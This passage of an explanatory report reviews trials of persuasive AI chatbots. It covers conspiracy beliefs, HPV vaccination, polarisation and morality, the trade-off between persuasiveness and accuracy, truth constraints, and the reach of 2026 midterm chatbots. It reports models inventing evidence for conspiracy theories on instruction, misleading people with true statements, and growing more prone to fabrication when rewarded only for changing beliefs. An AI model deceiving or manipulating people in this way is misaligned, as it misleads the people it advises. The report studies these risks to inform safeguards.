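The evidence that the conversation reduced prejudice is weaker. On average, it did not make participants feel more favourable towards Jews. Among the 266 who started out unfavourable, favourability rose by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, but there was no significant difference in a direct comparison a month later. The conversation also changed beliefs less among the most antisemitic participants, the people an anti-prejudice campaign would most want to reach.

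### Vaccines

Vaccine trials show that changing what people say about vaccination can fall far short of getting them vaccinated. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or who were unsure whether they had. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

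The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One received nothing, one read their own government's material on the vaccine for at least three minutes, and two talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. In one chatbot group it wrote in its usual style, and in the other it kept to three sentences per message.

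All three approaches initially raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, by 0.53 standard deviations for the government material, 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the brief chatbot. After 45 days, only the government material still had an effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. None of the three groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who received nothing, and American parents in those groups were no more likely to click on a link to book one.

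This comparison somewhat favored the leaflet. Parents had to keep it open for three minutes, and nearly all said they had read it carefully, which few people do with a leaflet in a waiting room. The trial was also slightly smaller than planned, so it could have missed a small lasting effect of the chatbots. But the trial is still a better guide for a health ministry than one that compares a chatbot with no intervention. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the senior researcher, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). In an earlier American trial that Sehgal and colleagues describe, a chatbot did beat an official brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and the researchers measured only their immediate intentions.

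A Chinese trial had almost the opposite result, with more parents arranging HPV vaccination for their daughters even though parents became no more willing to vaccinate. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou et al. (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to two weeks' access to a vaccine chatbot or to the usual local promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls, after about a fifth of those enrolled had dropped out. In the chatbot group, 7.1% booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group.

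Most of these parents had only booked an appointment. The chatbot group had 75 appointments and 17 vaccinations, compared with 24 and one in the comparison group. *Digital tools to enhance adherence to cervical cancer prevention practices*, a review of this field, cautions that the result reflects intention and early scheduling rather than a completed course of doses. However, two weeks was a short time to get an appointment, and many parents wanted a version of the vaccine that was expensive and in short supply.

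The chatbot probably did more to help willing parents act than to persuade unwilling ones. Over 70% of parents in each group were willing at the start, and this share fell slightly in both. Parents mostly asked the chatbot about side effects and eligibility, and many asked about cost and appointments. Nearly half of the parents in the chatbot group later consulted a health professional, compared with 18% in the other group. Prompts to use the chatbot may also have reminded parents about the vaccine, so we can't credit the conversations with the whole difference.

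The best evidence on actual vaccinations comes from *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, a trial of 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. The city offers this age group free vaccination against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection. One group used a chatbot four times over three months, and significantly more of them got vaccinated than in a group whose chatbot delivered standard material and couldn't answer questions. But the first group's chatbot used AI only to answer questions, and most of its advice followed fixed rules. Sehgal and colleagues warn against treating such a system as equivalent to one short conversation with a language model. The trial suggests that repeated contact, answers to practical questions and a free vaccine work well together.

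### Climate change

There is much less research on climate scepticism than on conspiracy theories, though Costello and colleagues include it among the views that conversations with language models have been able to address. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. People who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the material more credible, as did younger people and those familiar with ChatGPT. These are correlations, so they can't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, but they suggest that sceptics could be harder to convince than the average participant.

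A climate campaign would also have to choose what to measure. Someone can come to accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a carbon tax or keep the same car. An operator that wanted lower emissions would need evidence about those decisions, not just a fall in scepticism.

### Partisan hostility

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether talking to a chatbot could make political opponents dislike each other less. They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discuss a political issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot claimed to support either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers then measured how much more warmly participants felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that had averaged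 47.5 points at the start.

Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to an opponent who agreed reduced the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties by 5.3 points, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to a fellow partisan who disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt colder towards their own party. It is debatable whether the second result is an improvement. Participants did not change their positions on the issue, and they found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying.

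At least four weeks later, 82% of participants answered again, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. Only people who had met a fellow partisan who disagreed with them still showed an effect, seeing their own party as further from their position.

A deeper problem with turning this into a campaign is that a chatbot told to play a Republican who agrees with a Democrat about tariffs is not evidence of what Republicans think, while a real Republican's agreement would be some evidence. People may well overestimate how far apart the parties are, in which case the conversation might move them closer to the truth. But an honest operator could do this more directly by showing them real survey results. Kim and colleagues see the chatbot as a tool for studying how political contact works, and don't propose it as a way to deliver the remedy.

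### Moral views

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot can change how people reason about right and wrong. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong regardless of their results, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

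The researchers scored the two tendencies separately using a method called process dissociation, which relies on two kinds of dilemma. In the first, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the two theories disagree. In the second, the harm would do more damage than it prevents, so both theories reject it. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 50% of the first kind and 90% of the second. Their utilitarian score is the difference, 0.4, which reflects how much the consequences affect their answers. Their deontological score is 0.5 divided by (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which reflects how often they refuse to do harm when the consequences don't decide the matter.

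Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for, deontological or utilitarian, and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second study, Lyu and colleagues found that such shifts also affected how people judged social and political policies.

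These effects are large, but the first study was small and reused the same dilemmas each time, so some participants may have remembered conclusions they had reached with the chatbot without changing how they would approach a new dilemma. It is also hard to call either change prosocial, since philosophers have argued for centuries about which theory is right. The result is mainly a reason for caution, because a company could shift its users' moral views just by choosing how its model reasons.

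### How far the results reach

Most of these participants had volunteered to take a paid survey. Sehgal and colleagues paid theirs the equivalent of $18 an hour and required them to spend three minutes with the material. Rabb and colleagues think a central challenge outside a trial is getting people to talk to such a chatbot at all. The main exception is the Chinese trial, where teachers recruited the parents. About 80% of the parents in the chatbot group used it, typically for about three minutes.

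The experiments also had no opposition. A real campaign would have critics, and some would call its chatbot biased, which could matter a good deal. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased.

Most conversations were also short. Those about the two shootings averaged seven minutes, and Kim and colleagues allowed at most four exchanges. Longer or repeated conversations might have more lasting effects, as might newer models, but researchers would have to test this. Nearly all the outcomes were survey answers. The main exceptions are the vaccination trials and experiments on charitable giving, in which people donate real money.

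There is good evidence that a chatbot can make willing participants less confident in a well-known conspiracy theory. The evidence is fairly good for antisemitic theories and theories about recent events, though trials have not properly tested whether the effect lasts for recent events. There is only weak evidence that chatbots reduce climate scepticism or increase warmth towards Jews. For vaccination, the evidence is promising for chatbots that answer practical questions over several weeks, but poor for a single short attempt at persuasion. None of these trials found a lasting fall in partisan hostility or any fall in support for political violence. A ministry that wants more children vaccinated should therefore probably begin with a chatbot that answers parents' questions and helps them book an appointment, and test it against its existing leaflet.

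## How AI persuades, and whether it can be kept truthful

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying specific facts and arguments that address a person's own reasons for what they believe. An operator with good evidence can therefore persuade people without tricks. But people are poor at spotting false claims in these conversations, so the same method also works with falsehoods, and whoever builds the chatbot has to keep it accurate.

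### Why the arguments work

Suppose a parent tells the health ministry's chatbot that a neighbour's son stopped talking a few weeks after his measles vaccination. It can respond to that story, whereas a leaflet can only state that studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism. The chatbot can explain that children get the vaccine at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism, so the two sometimes coincide by chance, and cite a large Danish study that found no link. If the parent brings up mercury, it can add that the measles vaccine has never contained the mercury-based preservative that people worried about.

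The parent gives reasons, and the model responds within seconds with evidence about those reasons. It can do this on almost any subject, whereas a doctor could do it for vaccines but would struggle with the moon landings.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out what causes this effect by removing possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. In the standard version, which closely followed the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 made about 26 factual claims in about 1,200 words, and average belief fell by 10.9 points.

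In another version, the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. Its first message usually asked participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

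None of the other versions did detectably worse than the standard one. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the model had to inform people rather than persuade them, by 11.9 when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and by 13.8 when they told the model to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so a friendly tone or a longer answer might still help a little. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed reasoning, sources and precise detail, so we can't tell which of these matters most.

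AI is more persuasive to people who trust it, but it can also persuade people who have little trust in it. Costello and colleagues pooled one of these experiments with the two from 2024 and estimated an effect of 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. The conversations also worked on people whose friends and family shared their belief. This is encouraging for a ministry that wants to reach communities where most parents refuse vaccines, though the participants had all signed up for an online survey.

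The second experiment used GPT-5.2, a newer model, and tested whether people need a conversation at all. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8. The researchers estimate that the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%, after allowing for the small drop in a group that discussed an unrelated topic. A ministry could therefore consider a web page where parents type in a worry and get one careful answer. This might have most of a chatbot's effect, and one answer is much easier to check than a conversation.

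Conversation seems to add more when the subject is politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with 200-word messages by the same models. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The difference between the two studies is probably due in part to the single messages in *Just the Facts* being written in response to reasons that the participant had just typed out.

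### What makes a model more persuasive

That political study is the largest on the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

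Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences.

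The instructions that produced more factual claims also tended to produce larger effects, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In *Just the Facts*, the brief model made about a third fewer claims and was no less persuasive, but that experiment was too small to detect the difference we would expect. The brief model made only 8.5 fewer claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would reduce its effect by about 2.5 points.

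Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training, further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment made no clear difference. The other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, but only 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models. With a reward model, a small open model became at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

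It isn't settled which kind of training works best, since *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation helped but further training on people's preferences added nothing. The largest difference that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was between two versions of GPT-4o, and neither method produced it. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, apparently because OpenAI had changed its post-training. If an operator rents a commercial model, its chatbot could therefore become more or less persuasive overnight without the operator changing anything.

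Model size and personal data mattered less. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point, even when the model had the participant's age, gender, politics and reasons for their opinion. This fits with the importance of answering people's own reasons, since people give those reasons in conversation anyway. The ministry therefore has little to gain from buying data on parents or linking its chatbot to their medical records.

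Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave this instruction to four models that argued with Americans about immigration or the minimum wage. It slightly increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but reduced that of GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13. The models were also more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average and a video advertisement raised it by 14, though the video took at most a minute and the conversations typically ran to seven turns.

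Political opinions partly revert after these conversations. In the British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A belief about who killed Kennedy may be easier to change permanently than an opinion about taxes, since people keep hearing new arguments about taxes.

### AI against skilled people

Early language models were about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied considerably between studies, and several used GPT-3, which was already old.

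Recent models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several of them against people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. The AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

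The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness hardly changed, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write more like a human, limiting its messages to about 50 words and making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. This reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI was then as persuasive as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a short time. We can't tell whether length or speed matters more, because the researchers limited both at once. The debaters also had to type every answer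 afresh, whereas a ministry's staff could paste in prepared paragraphs.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI can persuade people to give money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, tried to win donations to the charity by text chat. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

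These are very small sums, and the researchers had just given people the money. Someone who gives 50 pence of a bonus won't necessarily set up a monthly payment from their bank account. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. The canvassers also worked in text, so they couldn't use their voices or faces. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but a charity would need a trial with people's own money before replacing its canvassers.

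The effects on political opinions faded too. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect that lasts a month might be enough for a referendum campaign, but a ministry that wants parents to come back for a second dose years later would probably have to talk to them again.

### The cost in accuracy

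The same political conversations contained a lot of errors. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to check 466,769 claims from their British study, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, which agreed closely (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

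| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points across models | From 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
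| Open models trained with ten times the computing power | +1.8 points | Higher |

The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), whereas the average version made 5.6, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

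However, the last row of the table shows that persuasion and accuracy can improve together, since larger open models were better at both. False claims also don't seem to be what makes a model persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts to offer doubtful ones. If so, an honest operator could drop the doubtful claims without losing much persuasiveness.

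Listeners won't filter out false claims for the operator. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is understandable, because few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, but it means an operator can't treat satisfied users as evidence that its chatbot is accurate.

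### Whether truth has an advantage

True conclusions might be easier to argue for, because better evidence supports them. Costello and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiments, in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. A version without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against, and the difference was not significant. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. People rated the model's arguments as stronger when it supported the conspiracy theory. They may have enjoyed hearing that their suspicions were right, and they reported learning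 more new information.

The true arguments had one advantage, which was that they more often changed people's beliefs by a large amount. With the unguarded model, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false arguments moved many people by a small amount.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues added a truth constraint, which is an instruction or check that limits a persuasive model to accurate claims. They told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. Arguing for a conspiracy theory now raised belief in it by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly less than before. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to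 6%.

The constraint worked partly because the model didn't always promote the theory it was assigned. In about 15% of conversations it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory once it had begun to list accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did promote the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as it had been without the constraint.

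This is the most useful result for a well-meaning operator, because it suggests that honesty makes a chatbot only slightly less persuasive when the operator is right, but much less persuasive when the operator is wrong. If the ministry's chatbot became much less persuasive after being told to be truthful, the ministry should treat that as a warning sign and look again at what it was promoting.

But the test was fairly easy. About 91% of the theories that participants named were clearly false, and most of the famous ones have thorough rebuttals online. A model has much less reliable information to draw on when experts disagree or a question is new. Dishonest operators can also leave the instruction out.

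Companies can build something similar into the model itself, but most had not done so when Costello and colleagues ran their fourth experiment. The researchers told four leading models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points. An operator would have to run its own tests on each new model, because a model's reputation and its scores on other benchmarks won't show how it responds to such instructions.

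The experiments also suggest that some mistakes can be corrected. One participant rated their belief that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails at 49 out of 100. Ordinary GPT-4o made up evidence for the theory, and the rating rose to 99. The researchers then had another instance of the model rebut the false claims, and the rating fell to 10. On average, participants also ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, the corrections came within minutes and the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, whereas a ministry might not discover an error for months.

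### True statements that mislead

A chatbot restricted to true statements can still lead people to false conclusions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flu vaccine cuts a healthy adult's risk of catching flu this winter from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. A chatbot could truthfully say that the vaccine halves the risk, without mentioning how small the risk was to begin with. Someone who thought that half of all adults catch flu each winter would then greatly overestimate the benefit, even though a fact-checker would find no error in what the chatbot said.

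Psychologists use the term paltering for creating a false impression with true statements. It doesn't require leaving anything out. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of distortion in language models, builds on experiments in which people judged the same facts differently depending on their wording, their order and the precision of the numbers.

Costello and colleagues found signs of paltering in their data. Among the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate, those where it argued for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the one with the truth constraint. A model can mislead with accurate claims by listing real coincidences, government lies and gaps in the record, and letting the listener connect them. The researchers therefore distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of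 the conclusion the claims support.

Training can make paltering more damaging. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined AI shopping assistants before and after training on people's ratings of their answers, the usual way to make chatbots helpful. Before this training, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm to people's choices. Afterwards, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, exceeding that of any other tactic in the study. This suggests that training a model to please people doesn't make it treat them fairly, but the finding is a correlation within conversations about products and may not apply to vaccines.

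A parent who asks a chatbot about risks is looking for an adviser and may not ask anyone else, so a chatbot that gives only the facts on one side takes advantage of that reliance. Supporters of persuasion can reply that all advocacy is selective. A barrister argues only one side, and a poster about smoking doesn't mention that nicotine helps some people concentrate. But a court also hears the opposing barrister, and readers know the poster is meant to persuade them. Telling parents that the chatbot is trying to persuade them would help, though they still couldn't know what it had left out.

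An operator could measure the problem by testing what people believe afterwards. The ministry could ask parents how likely they think a serious side effect is and how likely an unvaccinated child is to catch measles, then compare their answers with the best estimates. If parents came away underestimating the risk of side effects, the chatbot would be misleading them, even if every sentence was accurate. This is a better test than counting how many parents changed their minds, because it also detects persuasion that went too far.

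### Building a truthful persuader

Instructing a model to be truthful helps, but it leaves too many errors for a large campaign. Under that instruction, GPT-4o made about 12 relevant checkable claims per conversation, and 4% of the claims it made against conspiracy theories were still clearly false, or roughly one false claim in every two conversations. At this rate, a ministry that held 100,000 conversations would make nearly 50,000 false statements to parents.

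The ministry could reduce this number by making the chatbot answer from vetted documents. A scientific panel would approve a collection of studies, safety data and plain-language summaries, and the software would search it for relevant passages before each reply. The chatbot would write its answer from those passages and link to them. This is practical for measles, because most parents worry about the same few dozen things. It is much harder for conspiracy theories, where one person asks about the melting point of steel and the next about a shadow in a photograph. Even with good documents, a model can misread a passage or combine two incorrectly, so the ministry couldn't rely on the collection alone.

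A second model could check each claim before the parent sees it. Checkers like those in these studies agree fairly well with human experts, but they miss some false claims and flag some true ones. If a checker caught nine out of ten false claims, the ministry would still make about 5,000 false statements in 100,000 conversations. If it also blocked some true claims, parents would get vaguer answers. People should therefore review a sample of conversations, paying particular attention to claims about side effects, where an error could do the most harm.

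Checking takes time and may leave the chatbot with fewer claims to make. The debater experiments suggest that this would make it somewhat less persuasive. But the slow, brief version still did as well as coached debating champions, which should be enough for a ministry with a good case.

Refusal rules would cover what the chatbot must not argue. It should keep to claims the ministry has authority to promote, which would rule out arguing for the school rule. It should say when the evidence is weak, and stop persuading when the parent is right to refuse. For example, a child who had a severe allergic reaction to a first dose should not get a second, and a chatbot that kept arguing with that child's parent could do serious harm even if every general fact it cited was true.

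The ministry should also be careful about training its own model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased bad conduct, including fabrication. The ministry would run this risk if it rewarded its model only when parents became more willing to vaccinate. Explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also counted how the model persuaded could improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Persuasion* that even training on persuasive texts about benign topics can make a model more inclined to persuade people on controversial and harmful ones. If an existing model with careful instructions is effective enough, the ministry has little reason to take these risks.

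Finally, the ministry would need to log every reply, along with the instructions in force, the model version, the passages the software found and the checker's verdict. Without these logs, it couldn't tell whether an error came from a bad document, a misreading or an update by the model's supplier, and it couldn't find other parents who had received the same wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the debater experiments, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts because they often contain personal data, and because anyone who had transcripts marked with how much each person's views changed could use them to train a more persuasive model. The ministry's logs would carry the same risks, so it should store parents' names and answers separately from the conversations and bar its developers from using the combined records for training.

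## Reaching enough people to matter

A chatbot can be very persuasive in conversation and still leave public opinion almost unchanged, because most people never talk to it. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then deciding whether to accept it. Experiments usually skip the first step by paying people to take part. A health ministry can't skip it, so how it reaches people may matter more than which model it uses.

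### From one conversation to a million people

The average shift among everyone an operator invites is:

**uptake × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts**

Uptake is the share of people offered a conversation who take part in it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reports that one campaign's chatbots got a reply from 1.7% of the voters they texted in the 2026 US midterm elections. If the ministry texted 1,000,000 parents, the same rate would yield 17,000 replies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured an effect of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among British adults who discussed a policy with a chatbot. If each parent who replied shifted by that much, the average shift across all 1,000,000 would be 0.017 × 12.6, or about 0.21 points, before any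 fading.

The ministry would probably have fewer than 17,000 real conversations, because a reply can be a single insult. In the same campaign, 10% to 20% of those who replied kept going for an hour or more. Counting only those people would give the ministry 1,700 to 3,400 conversations and an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04 points. An hour is too strict a threshold, since most laboratory conversations last less than 15 minutes, so the best estimate lies between these figures and those for all 17,000 replies.

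The 12.6-point figure is also generous. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which an earlier study had found large effects. Their participants were paid volunteers who had to write at least two messages and who gave their opinions again immediately afterwards. The figure is a before-and-after change, so some of it may reflect participants' wish to please the researchers. The chatbot also had instructions to hide its aim, which a transparent operator could not do.

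The effect then fades. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Americans discuss college tuition for illegal immigrants with a chatbot. Support rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 57% of that increase (0.21 points) remained after five weeks. If the ministry's effect, also 0.21 points, faded at the same rate, it would fall to 0.12 points. In the experiments with champion debaters, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which would reduce the ministry's effect to 0.03 points.

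This arithmetic treats the 983,000 parents who don't reply as unaffected, but an unwanted text can annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that persuasive outreach made people in the United States and Britain more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and to think worse of the organisation behind it. If the text lowered support among the parents who don't reply by an average of 0.22 points, the loss would cancel the whole gain.

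A small average effect can still matter when a decision is close. Chen and colleagues estimate that having one conversation with each of a hundred people yields about five votes a month later. At that rate, 17,000 conversations would yield about 850 votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

Vaccination differs from a close election because every additional child counts equally. In the Chinese HPV trial, access to a chatbot raised the share of parents who booked or obtained a vaccination by about five percentage points. The same gain among 17,000 parents would be about 900 bookings. But an ordinary reminder doesn't need a reply. In an American trial with nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, text reminders raised flu vaccination by about two percentage points, which among a million parents would be 20,000 vaccinations. Hesitant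 parents would respond less than pharmacy customers, but even a reminder one-twentieth as effective would do better than the chatbot. The ministry can also send one text with both a booking link and an offer to answer questions.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first large test of AI canvassing outside the laboratory, and few voters took part. Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor hired Convos, a company that builds texting chatbots. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The group texted 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. Taylor won by so much that the texts can't have decided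 the race.

Other figures come from companies that sell these services, so they should be treated with some caution. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a partner at Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people respond. The company's totals of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations work out to about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if the company texted each person several times. The trade site CMOtech reports a 2% response rate for nearly 71,000 texts from another supplier, aKillion, and a peak rate of 4.77%.

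The low response probably has several causes. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains that American voters get so many campaign texts that they have begun to ignore them. One woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she received up to five a day and had no idea who was behind them. She said an AI would not change this. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns use technology, said AI should not be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Phone calls had done no better. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) reports that when an Ohio congressional candidate tried an AI caller in 2024, fewer than one in ten people picked up, and most of those hung up within seconds.

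Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI than on chatbots. Tadepalli puts spending on these advertisements at $187 million or more, about 90% of it by Republicans. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked well, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a modest one, because many other things move an election by four points. It also has little to do with conversation. One AI-generated advertisement that Deseret News (2026) describes shows Senator John Cornyn of Texas appearing to dance with a Democrat, and viewers could not argue with it. The formula predicts that the chatbots' effect would not be visible in the polls. Even if every conversation works as well as it does in the laboratory, the shift would be a fifth of a point,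 which is far smaller than polling error. So we can't tell from the election results whether chatbots persuade voters less in real life or just reached too few of them.

Most of the political consulting industry hasn't tried using chatbots to talk with voters yet. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey*, most consultants still used AI for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research. Even Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia whose campaign used chatbots to text voters, told CBS News that he was personally "pretty against AI". To learn how these conversations affect voters, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to text, then survey both those it texted and those it didn't.

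### Whether attention will remain the limit

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. In Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, he expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill. Tadepalli adds that people who join a study have agreed to read long arguments and may not hold their views very firmly.

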